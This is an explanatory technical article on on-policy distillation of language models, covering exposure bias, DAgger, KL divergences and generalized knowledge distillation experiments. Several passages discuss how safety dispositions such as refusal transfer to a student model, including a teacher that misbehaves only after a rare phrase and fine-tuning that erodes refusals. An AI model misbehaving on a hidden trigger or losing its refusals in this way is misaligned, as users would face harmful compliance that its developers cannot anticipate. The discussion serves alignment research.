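# On-policy distillation: training a student model on its own text under a teacher's grading

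## How on-policy distillation works and what it might transfer

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. The student writes some text, and for each token (a small piece of text), the teacher computes the probability that it would have written the same token at that point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In off-policy distillation, which is older and simpler, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to reproduce it.

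Developers adopted on-policy distillation mainly because it improves small models at tasks like mathematics at low cost. But a student might also pick up the teacher's other behaviors, such as refusing some requests, hedging some answers, following instructions or drifting from them, and occasionally giving advice that could hurt someone. Good mathematics scores don't show whether a student picks up these behaviors more reliably when the teacher grades the student's own text than when the student copies text the teacher wrote.

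### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prefix is the prompt plus everything generated so far. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call it the "state", the reinforcement learning term for the situation in which a system picks its next action. A trajectory, which many papers call a "rollout", is one complete generated text or one complete series of actions by an AI agent.

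Distillation is any training of a student model on a teacher model's text or probabilities. The teacher is usually the larger model. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt, such as a safety policy or a worked answer.

When a language model generates text, each token it draws becomes part of its next prefix, so the prefix includes any mistakes it has made. In ordinary training on someone else's text, the prefix at each step is the correct one, whatever the model itself would have written. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. It causes errors to accumulate, because one mistake puts the model on a prefix unlike anything in its training data, where another mistake is more likely.

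Ranzato and colleagues show why it isn't enough to feed the model its own words during training and keep the original text as the answer key. Suppose the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" a second time. A fixed text has no sensible continuation for a prefix that does not occur in it, but a teacher model can process any prefix and return a distribution for what comes next. This idea predates language-model distillation. In the 2011 algorithm DAgger, an expert labelled the situations that a learner had reached by itself, and the algorithm came with a bound on how far errors can accumulate.

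### Who writes the text, and how much feedback comes back

In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines sort the common training methods by where the trajectories come from and how dense the feedback on them is.

| Method | Who writes the trajectories | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher text | Teacher | A target at every token |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Typically one reward per trajectory |
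| On-policy distillation | Student | A score at every token |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give each token of a given text a higher probability. When the teacher wrote the text, SFT is the simplest form of off-policy distillation. A richer form trains the student to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution at each position in that text. In both forms, the student learns to predict the next token from prefixes the teacher wrote.

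In reinforcement learning, the student writes the whole attempt and a grader then returns a single number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The student therefore trains on prefixes it wrote itself, but the number does not show where an attempt went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. Training makes that attempt less likely but does not show the student whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made a mistake in the arithmetic.

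In theory, the difference in information density is large. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning provides a roughly constant amount per trajectory. One run with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each would provide about 320,000 bits if each attempt yielded one bit. For reasoning trajectories longer than 10,000 tokens, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the yield at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. The same essay warns that these figures are ceilings on what a model could learn. Some bits are also more useful than others, since a model nearly always benefits from learning whether an attempt succeeded, but not from learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

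On-policy distillation trains the student on prefixes it wrote itself and adds dense feedback from the teacher. The student writes a batch of trajectories, and the teacher computes its own probability for each token the student chose, in a single pass over the text. The algorithm compares the two models' probabilities at each position, updates the student, and has the updated student write a new batch. Since every token has its own score, training can also use unfinished trajectories. The algorithm usually treats the text as fixed while it computes an update. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) adopted this simplification for stability and speed. New batches matter because the student keeps changing. Text from an earlier version of the student was on-policy when it was written, but as Song and Zheng point out, it goes stale, and having the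 teacher score it again does not make it on-policy for the current student.

### The score for one token

The simplest score is a logarithm of a ratio:

score = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student samples a token to which it gave probability 0.6, and the teacher gives that token 0.05 at the same prefix. The score is ln(0.05/0.6) = −2.48, and the update makes the token less likely. If at another position the student samples a token to which it gave 0.3, and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is ln(0.6/0.3) = +0.69, and the update makes that token more likely. The score is zero when both models give the token the same probability.

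Thinking Machines had a large model grade a small model's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but the small model treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The heavy penalties fell on the tokens that began the phrases that led to the mistake. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the preceding text. Each token's score measures how unlikely the token is under the teacher, given the text before it, and not whether the token is true or harmless.

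Sampled-token scoring, in which the teacher reports only its probability for the token the student drew, has a further limit. A score of −2.48 pushes that token down but doesn't show which token would be better. Song and Zheng explain that the update raises the other tokens' raw scores (the numbers a model converts into probabilities) in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. It therefore does very little directly to raise a token that the teacher favours but the student almost never produces. Full-distribution matching avoids this by training the student against the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or for the most likely few dozen or hundred, but it requires more computation and data transfer.

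### Two ways to measure the gap

A score concerns one token. To compare two whole distributions one averages the log ratio over all tokens, and the result depends on whose probabilities do the weighting. This gives two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With S(v) for the student's probability of token v and T(v) for the teacher's:

forward KL = Σ T(v) · ln[T(v)/S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ S(v) · ln[S(v)/T(v)]

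With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Both quantities are zero when student and teacher match exactly and positive otherwise. Reverse KL is the negative of the average token score over the student's own draws, so engineers can treat the score as a reward and reuse their reinforcement learning code.

We can see how much the two can differ by comparing two imperfect students of a teacher that splits nearly all its probability between two tokens.

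| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Student B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

By reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability, student A is closer to the teacher. A puts almost all its probability on a token that is also likely under the teacher, and its shortfall on token 2 hardly matters because A gives that token a weight of only 0.01. Student B puts a third of its probability on token 3, where the teacher puts one percent. That alone adds ⅓ × ln(0.333/0.01) = 1.17 nats to B's divergence, and the other two tokens subtract 0.26. Forward KL reverses the ranking because it weights each token by the teacher's probability. Token 2 now has a weight of 0.495, so A's shortfall there adds 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.01) = 1.93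 nats, while B's excess on token 3 has little effect.

The three tokens could also begin three different replies to a borderline request, namely a refusal, a clarifying question and compliance. The teacher refuses about half the time, asks about half the time and complies once in a hundred. Student A has copied one of the teacher's two main habits and dropped the other. Student B has kept both, but also complies in a third of cases. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it favors students like A, and forward KL "mode-covering" because it favors students like B. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice on ordinary tasks depends on the task, and that reverse KL tended to give less varied text. The risk is clearer for a safety habit, because in covering both of the teacher's main habits, student B also learns to comply, which the teacher almost never does.

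Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that both versions push the student in the same direction when it is close to a perfect match with the teacher. The difference between them matters only when the student is too small to copy the teacher or starts far from it.

Whether to train on-policy and whether to use reverse KL are separate choices, though papers often treat them as one. As Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, the two are paired because a token drawn from the student gives an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, while a token drawn from the teacher gives one of forward KL. But when the teacher's full distribution is available, either measure can be used on either model's text. Zucchet and Linderman tried all four combinations with a small Qwen3 student on mathematics problems and tracked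 entropy, a measure of how widely the student spreads its probability. Reverse KL lowered entropy and forward KL raised it, whichever model had written the text. The source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller, with on-policy text raising entropy slightly. Many experiments change both the text source and the KL measure at once, so their results can't show which one altered the student.

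### Dispositions, and why mathematics scores do not settle the matter

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Researchers measure it by how often the behaviour appears on prompts outside the training set. The usual measure for refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages this rate over four sets of such requests. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) have another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 on coherence.

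Such rates are rough measures. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that a single rate depends on the mix of prompts used and can fail to separate what a model tends to do from what it is able to do. They add that a tendency, unlike a skill, can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

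Still, rates are enough to show that models with similar skills can have different dispositions. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model towards opposite choices in scenarios where a goal conflicts with somebody's safety. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the two scored 74.0% and 74.5%. On held-out scenarios of the same kind, one avoided the harmful action in 25% of cases and the other in 56%. A developer who chose a teacher by exam score could have chosen either. Training for skill can also damage a disposition. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had received conventional safety training on school mathematics problems, and found that it complied with harmful requests far more often afterwards.

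The same split may appear when training methods are compared. When Piskorz and colleagues distilled medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning into a one-billion-parameter student, the best on-policy configuration averaged 72% accuracy and the best off-policy one 73%, so who wrote the text made almost no difference to skill. But on-policy text combined with reverse KL left students with less of the teacher's incidental style. If dispositions transfer the way style does, which is far from certain, the on-policy method might transfer them less well.

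On-policy distillation may transfer the teacher's behaviour better than off-policy training because the student learns from prefixes it wrote itself. For example, a teacher that refuses to help with a scam from its first word produces no half-written scams, so a student trained on the teacher's text gets no practice in stopping midway. If the student begins to comply in its own text, it is trained on the teacher's probabilities at that point. Shang and colleagues chose on-policy training partly for this reason. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the corresponding weakness of off-policy training: a student can reproduce the teacher's outputs on the training prompts without fully acquiring the behaviour that made them reliable.

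However, sampled-token scoring only grades what the student writes. If the student never asks a clarifying question, the teacher has none to reward, whereas a single teacher-written example would contain one. The teacher's probabilities may also be poor guidance where the argument relies on them. Song and Zheng caution that even a capable teacher can mislead after a prefix that the student has already got wrong.

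## DAgger: why a learner needs correction on its own mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task such as driving by copying someone who does it well. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger and gave the argument for on-policy correction its standard form. Researchers in this field call the teacher an "expert", the student a "learner", and simply copying the teacher's demonstrations "behaviour cloning". In driving, the state might be a camera image instead of a text prefix.

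### How small errors add up

Suppose a student trained on demonstrations disagrees with its teacher in a fraction e of the states the teacher visits. If the student then runs by itself for T steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, its expected total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²e. One factor of T arises because the student has T chances to make a first mistake. The other comes from exposure bias, because after one mistake the student may incur the full loss at every remaining step.

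Now suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction e of the states that the student itself visits. The bound is then uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove this by comparing runs in which the student controls the first few steps and the teacher controls the rest. Giving the student one more step changes the outcome only if the two disagree at that step. The probability of a disagreement is e on average, and each one adds at most u to the total cost, so handing over all T steps, one at a time, adds at most uTe.

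With e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the first bound is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100. The second, with u = 1, is 0.1. Under the first bound, a student that agrees with its teacher 99.99% of the time could still incur a tenth of the maximum possible cost. If the first mistake ruins every later step, the expected cost is about 48, nearly half the first bound.

The second bound depends on recoverability, the assumption that u is small. This assumption holds if the teacher can recover from the student's mistake within a few steps, as a driver can after drifting towards the kerb. If one wrong action can spoil the whole run, u may be as large as T, in which case the second bound is also 100. A language model can often recover, for example by stopping halfway through writing a scam email, but an agent that has already sent the email can't undo it.

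The comparison between 100 and 0.1 also makes the second method look slightly better than it is, because e measures error on the teacher's states in the first bound and on the student's own states in the second. A student can reach a low error on the teacher's states just by fitting the demonstrations, but to reach a low error on its own states it has to train on those states, which change whenever the student does.

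### The algorithm

DAgger deals with the moving target by going round in a loop:

1. The teacher performs the task. The algorithm records each state with the teacher's action and trains a first student on the records.
2. The current student performs the task, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole collection.
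5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the algorithm keeps the student that does best in validation.

In step 2, the teacher may also take some of the actions, with a probability that decreases each round. This keeps an error-prone early student from filling the collection with states that a better student would never see.

The guarantee depends on step 4, in which each student trains on all the data collected so far. This makes DAgger a "no-regret" method, meaning that over many rounds the students' average error approaches that of the best single student chosen in hindsight. At least one student must then have an error on its own states close to that hindsight error, and the uTe bound applies to it. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

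The proof requires a no-regret learner. Ross and colleagues obtain one by assuming that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one minimum), but the loss of a large neural network isn't. The hindsight error is also small only if a single student can imitate the teacher well across all the collected states.

On-policy distillation keeps steps 2 and 3 but uses the teacher's probabilities instead of a single action. It usually drops step 4, training on each new batch of text and then discarding it.

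### Two games and a handwriting test

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human demonstrated steering on a track floating in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. The student computed its steering as a linear function of a shrunken game image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. A student trained by plain copying did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method that uses a random mixture of successive students, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

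For Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The DAgger student averaged 2,980 units when the teacher controlled only the first round, and 3,030 when the teacher's share of control halved each round. The student that only copied the teacher's demonstrations did much worse, often because Mario got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from one.

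The third test was reading handwritten words letter by letter, using each predicted letter to help predict the next. A classifier that treated each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain was probably smaller than in the earlier tests because a wrong prediction changes only a small part of the student's next input.

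The game results are striking, but both students were simple linear models, and the teacher was a person in one game and a planner in the other. Neither student could have copied its teacher exactly, however many demonstrations it had.

### When copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that if the student can represent its teacher exactly, plain copying need not do worse over long horizons. They analyse copying with log loss, which penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each of the teacher's actions. SFT on teacher-written text uses the same loss, so the result applies directly to off-policy distillation.

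For a deterministic teacher, one that always takes the same action in a given state, their bound is:

shortfall ≤ 8R · ln(2M/δ) / n

The shortfall is the reward the student loses relative to the teacher. R is the largest total reward a run can earn, M is the number of candidate students training chooses among, n is the number of independent demonstrations, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The teacher must be among the candidates, a condition called realizability. With R = 1, M = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the shortfall is at most about 0.01, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

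This result is compatible with the T²e bound because the two analyses concern different errors. The older analysis shows that the error *per step* falls as 1/n, so the chance of going wrong somewhere in a run could still be T times larger. Foster and colleagues show that with log loss, the chance of departing from the teacher *anywhere in the run* falls as 1/n. That chance is the same whether the student or a deterministic teacher is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree.

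The bound can still depend on the number of steps, T. If every step earns a reward, R grows with T and so does the bound. If the student has separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of M grows with T, and DAgger can do better than copying. But a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. For students like that, Foster and colleagues construct a recoverable problem on which every method, on-policy or not, loses at least a constant times T/n. So no on-policy method can beat log-loss copying on every problem with such students.

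Language models sample their tokens, so they are not deterministic teachers. For random teachers, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in general as 1/√n. It still doesn't depend on length if R is fixed, and on-policy correction still brings no general improvement.

Their experiments mostly support this. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the copying student's shortfall did not grow on longer runs. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also take a more complex model to represent.

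### Small students and noisy teachers

A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters can rarely represent the teacher exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and give distillation into a weaker student as an example. They use squared Hellinger distance to measure the gap between two models' distributions over whole texts. Even if some available student has a gap of only 0.0001 from the teacher, training by next-token prediction can pick one whose gap is about T times larger, where T is the text's length in tokens. For 1,000 tokens that is on the order of 0.1, so error again compounds with length.

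This does not show that DAgger is better, though. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a factor of T is unavoidable for any method that adds up separate losses for each token. Their proof also covers Forward, an on-policy forerunner of DAgger that trains a separate student for each step. Another estimator avoids the factor, but it is impractical to compute. The proof uses an extreme example, with a mismatch that is exponentially small in T, so it does not establish what usually happens.

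*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) tested students of different sizes on four simple control tasks. The teacher was a network with 64 neurons per layer, and the students had between 2 and 64. Copying and DAgger both did well when the student was as large as the teacher, and both got worse as it shrank. A third algorithm, OVI, did well at every size. Like DAgger, it queries the teacher in states the student visits, but it learns to estimate how much reward each action leads to instead of learning the teacher's exact choices. The paper also proves that a student able to learn only these estimates, and not the exact choices, needs on-policy access to the teacher.

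However, OVI is a poor example to follow for passing on dispositions. In a synthetic task, its student came to earn as much reward as the teacher, but the student's trajectories stayed as far from the teacher's as before. The trajectories of a student trained with DAgger moved closer to the teacher's.

On-policy training sometimes works better even when the student is as large as the teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by modeling the teacher as a good model corrupted by occasional random errors. If 1% of tokens are corrupt, only about one in 23,000 texts of 1,000 tokens is free of errors. To match the clean model, an off-policy student may need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with text length. When the student writes the text, the teacher's errors corrupt individual labels but do not affect the rest of the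 text, and the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially. The general version of this result assumes that the algorithm knows the rate and type of corruption.

Their experiments support a variant of on-policy distillation more than the standard method. In one task, the student had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. With a clean teacher, the student learned fastest by plain copying. When each token had a 20% chance of corruption, the student learned nothing from either copying or standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. With the variant, in which the student always writes its most probable token, it reached perfect accuracy. On school mathematics problems with a clean teacher four times the student's size, every on-policy method clearly beat copying.

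DAgger's logic also implies that the text should come from the *current* student. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, tested this by having the student write all its text once, before any training, and reusing that text throughout. On competition mathematics, this fixed text beat fresh text, which the student rewrites as it trains, for 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs. One 1.7-billion-parameter student started at 9.0% accuracy and reached 26.2% with fresh text and 39.8% with fixed text, while its teacher scored 47.5%. The fixed student text also beat teacher-written text on both pairs where they were compared. Refreshing the student's text often hurt, especially when the two models began with very different predictions. Zhao and colleagues think the fresh text drifted too far from anything the teacher would write. DAgger keeps all its early data, so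 it may be less exposed to this problem than on-policy distillation.

### Dispositions after an unusual prefix

These theorems suggest when it should matter whether the student trains on its own text or the teacher's, though none of them is about refusal or caution. The guarantee for copying limits how often the student leaves the teacher's path, but it puts almost no limit on what the student does after leaving. If the two agree on 99.9% of runs, the rest will barely lower average reward. But the student could lack a disposition that shows only in the remaining 0.1%, and a user can put the model in that situation every time by typing the opening of its reply.

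Suppose the teacher produces the half-written scam in one of every 100,000 texts and the student produces it in one of every 200. In 50,000 training texts, the off-policy student sees half an example on average, while the on-policy student sees about 250, each with the teacher's probabilities for what should come next. On-policy training should have its largest advantage on prefixes like this one, which the student reaches much more often than the teacher. The advantage should be small if both models often reach a prefix, or if the student can represent the teacher and has plenty of its demonstrations. This prediction also assumes that the teacher still gives good guidance after the prefix, and *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that such guidance gets worse late in a student's text.

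A student that reaches the prefix may still not learn the teacher's choice if it starts out strongly against it. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student with several teachers, and suggests counting the initial student as one of them when training keeps the model close to its starting point. Forward KL then leads to the average of the teachers' probabilities, and reverse KL to their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the teacher refuses with probability 0.99 and the initial student with probability 0.001. With equal weights, forward KL gives a refusal rate of about 50% and reverse KL about 24%. If the initial student refuses with probability 0.5 instead, forward KL gives about 75% and reverse KL about 91%. Reverse KL, which is usually used with on-policy text, should therefore strengthen a disposition the student already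 partly has, but struggle to install one it almost rules out.

On-policy training has no theoretical advantage on prefixes that neither model reaches. Foster and colleagues describe a problem with a state where seeing the teacher's action once would be enough to identify the teacher's policy. Copying the teacher doesn't reveal that action because the teacher never visits the state, and DAgger doesn't reveal it because the student has no reason to go there. The same difficulty arises with a teacher that misbehaves only after a rare phrase. Unless the training prompts contain the phrase, or the student generalises from other text in a way these theorems don't describe, correction on its own mistakes will not teach the student how the teacher behaves after the phrase.

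## Generalized knowledge distillation: mixing student text and teacher text

In the late 2010s, the dominant way to distil a text generator was off-policy. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a large translation model translate the training sentences, then trained a small model on the translations. In *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020) recognised this as behaviour cloning and adapted DAgger to text. During training, they replaced more and more of the fixed text with the student's own output, and the teacher supplied a target at every token.

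This only makes sense if a teacher can continue a text that a weaker model has begun. Lin and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The teacher alone scored 33.8 and a weaker model 28.6. When the weaker model began each translation and the teacher finished it, the score was 31.4, so the teacher recovered just over half of the difference.

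Agarwal and colleagues made the mixture of student and teacher text and the measure of the gap between the two models separate settings. They named the method generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) in *Generalized Knowledge Distillation for Auto-regressive Language Models* (2023) and presented it at ICLR 2024 as *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*.

### The objective

GKD compares the teacher's and student's next-token distributions at every position in a text and averages over the text's L tokens:

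gap(text) = (1/L) · Σ D(teacher's distribution at token n, student's distribution at token n)

D can be any divergence, such as forward or reverse KL. Training minimises a weighted average of this gap over two sources of text:

loss = (1 − λ) · (average gap on a fixed dataset) + λ · (average gap on the student's own trajectories)

The fixed dataset can contain human reference texts or teacher-generated ones. The weight λ (lambda) is the fraction of training text that comes from the student. With λ = 0 and forward KL, GKD is ordinary off-policy distillation on the teacher's probabilities. With λ = 1, all the text is on-policy. In their comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues treat the method of Lin and colleagues as the case with λ = 0.5 and forward KL.

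For D, they also tried a compromise between the two KL measures, the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). With T for the teacher's distribution and S for the student's:

JSD(β) = β · KL(T‖M) + (1 − β) · KL(S‖M), where M = β·T + (1 − β)·S

Here KL(A‖B) is the average of ln(A/B) over A's probabilities. Forward KL becomes infinite if the student gives zero probability to a token the teacher might write. JSD stays finite because the blend M contains some of both distributions, and with β = 0.5 it is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training with JSD behaves much like training with forward KL when β is near 0, and much like training with reverse KL when β is near 1. In the earlier example, where the teacher mostly refuses or asks a question, JSD(0.1) is lower for the student that kept both habits, while JSD(0.9) is slightly lower for the student that kept only one.

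### One training step

At each step, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most λ, the algorithm takes a batch of prompts and the student writes a reply to each. Otherwise it takes a batch of prompts with ready-made replies from the dataset. Both models process every text, giving two next-token distributions at each position. The algorithm computes the divergence between them, averages it over the batch, and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it. Each batch therefore comes entirely from one source, and with λ = 0.5 each source supplies about half the batches. Hugging Face's *Generalized Knowledge Distillation Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, describes the same random draw for each batch.

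The student has to write passable text from the start, or the teacher has nothing useful to grade. Agarwal and colleagues therefore began with students that had already gone through SFT. Having the student write text during training also takes time. On arithmetic problems, training this way took 1.8 to 2.2 times as much compute as training on a fixed dataset.

### Why no gradient flows through sampling

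When the student writes the text, changing its parameters affects the expected gap by changing both the student's probabilities at each prefix and which prefixes it reaches. GKD calculates only the first effect and treats the finished text as if it had come from a dataset.

Suppose a student opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Sorry". After "Sure", its later tokens differ from the teacher's by 2 nats in total, and after "Sorry" they match exactly. The expected later gap is 1 nat, and the student could reduce it by opening with "Sure" less often. GKD moves the probability of "Sure" towards the teacher's without accounting for this effect, and separately corrects the tokens that follow.

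This makes each update almost the same as a step of ordinary supervised training with the teacher's probabilities as targets. Including the second effect would require the estimators used in reinforcement learning, which are noisy because they depend on which texts the student samples. Leaving out this effect biases the gradient but makes it much less variable, as Zucchet and Linderman note. The concurrent method MiniLLM includes the effect and needs several additional measures to keep training stable, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

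The bias does no harm if the student can match the teacher at every prefix, because the gap is then zero whichever texts the student writes. It could harm a student that is too small to do that. The student might open a reply as its teacher would and then continue badly, and GKD would not teach it to choose an opening it could continue better.

### Summaries, translations and arithmetic

The main experiments used Google's T5 models. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the three students had 77 million (T5-small), 250 million (T5-base) and 800 million (T5-large). Agarwal and colleagues compared GKD with SFT on teacher-written text and with training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on a fixed dataset.

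| Task | Measure | Teacher | Students before distillation | Improvement relative to older distillation methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news articles (XSum) | ROUGE-2 | 22 | small 13.4, base 17.9, large 19.6 | 2.1 times |
| English-to-German translation (WMT14) | BLEU | 28 | small 25.5, base 27.3 | 1.7 times |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | % correct | about 27 | small 4.6 | 1.9 times |

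ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. The last column gives the ratio of GKD's improvement over the starting student to an older method's, averaged across student sizes. If the older method raised a score by 2 points, a ratio of 2.1 means GKD raised it by 4.2. In translation, T5-base started only 0.7 points below its teacher, so a 1.7-fold advantage there may amount to less than a point.

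In summarization, the smallest student performed nearly as well as PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. The comparison favors the student, though, because it had trained on the task, while PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt. When Agarwal and colleagues increased the training data from 0.5% to 25% of the dataset, on-policy GKD raised the student's score six times as much as off-policy distillation or the method of Lin and colleagues did.

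For arithmetic, the students first trained on about 5,300 worked solutions written by PaLM. An earlier team had filtered these to keep only those with the right final answer. The prompt included four worked examples, and an external calculator did the calculations in the student's answer. On-policy training again did best.

Another arithmetic test used a teacher and student of the same size. The teacher, which had trained on the problems, got 20.5% right, and the student, which had not, got 14.4%. After distillation the student did better than its teacher, and on-policy text worked better than fixed text. A shortage of parameters can't explain the advantage of on-policy text here. Foster and colleagues' theorem on copying allows for it, because the theorem's guarantee depends on having enough demonstrations.

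Agarwal and colleagues also used distillation for instruction tuning, training a model on a broad collection of instructions, and reported sizeable gains on MMLU and BBH, two collections of knowledge and reasoning questions. These scores measure whether the student answers exam questions correctly, but give little evidence of whether it follows a user's instructions as reliably as its teacher does.

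### How much student text, and which divergence

Agarwal and colleagues tested λ at 0, 0.5 and 1. In summarization, students trained partly or entirely on their own text consistently beat students trained only on fixed text. In arithmetic, student text alone usually beat an equal mixture of student and fixed text. Results were less uniform in translation, where an equal mixture with reverse KL worked best for T5-base in one set of tests, and student text alone worked best for T5-small.

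Replacing all the fixed text with student text was therefore usually a good choice, but the mixture might be safer for teaching a disposition that the student never shows in its own text. The experiments did not test this, since every student could already attempt its task.

The effect of the divergence depended on how the trained student picked its tokens. In summarization, the divergences gave similar scores when the student always wrote its most probable token. When it sampled from its full distribution, reverse KL and JSD(0.9) did best and forward KL did poorly. The reason may be that forward KL leaves too much probability on tokens the teacher would rarely write, which does no harm until sampling draws one of them. A test of refusals that uses only the most probable reply could miss the same problem.

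A student's summaries grew steadily more alike as Agarwal and colleagues changed the training divergence from forward KL through JSD to reverse KL.

The ranking of the divergences changed with the task. Forward KL did well in arithmetic, although reverse KL beat it for the two larger students. In translation, the results favoured reverse KL and JSD(0.9) in one set of tests and JSD(0.1) in another, so the best choice there is unclear.

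Agarwal and colleagues also sharpened the teacher's distribution in the arithmetic tests and in the summarization tests that used sampling. They set the teacher's temperature to 0.1, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. A teacher that normally gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then give them about 0.98 and 0.02. This can help when one answer is right, but it would distort a disposition. If the first token began a refusal and the second began an answer, a teacher that normally refuses 60% of the time would train the student to refuse almost every time.

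### Adding a reward for factual consistency

Distillation can pass on a teacher's faults as well as its skills. Even large summarization models make claims that the article doesn't support, and a student that copies one closely will probably do the same. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this by combining GKD with reinforcement learning. The two fit together easily because both train on text the student has just written. The combined objective, which training maximises, is:

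(1 − α) · (average reward) − α · (average gap from the teacher)

With α = 1, this is pure distillation. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a similar penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. GKD instead penalises distance from the teacher, so the student can optimise the reward and learn the teacher's skill at the same time.

In the experiment, the reward depended on textual entailment, meaning whether the summary follows from the article. A separate model judged entailment, so no human had to rate the summaries. The trained student's summaries were substantially more consistent with the articles than its teacher's, and its ROUGE-2 score also improved greatly.

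This is an early case of using on-policy distillation to shape a behaviour as well as a skill. Unsupported claims are partly a failure of ability, but sticking to the source also resembles the caution that developers want to pass on. The teacher was less consistent than the student, so the extra consistency must have come from the reward. Distillation helped the student write good summaries while it learned. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can add a behaviour during on-policy distillation, but not that the teacher's own behaviour transfers well.

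### From small T5 models to current practice

Agarwal and colleagues ended their ICLR slides by advising the use of the student's own text when distilling for an SFT task. They tested this mainly on one narrow task at a time, with students up to 38 times smaller than the teacher. The texts were short, with limits of 64 tokens for a summary, 80 for a translation and 320 for an arithmetic solution.

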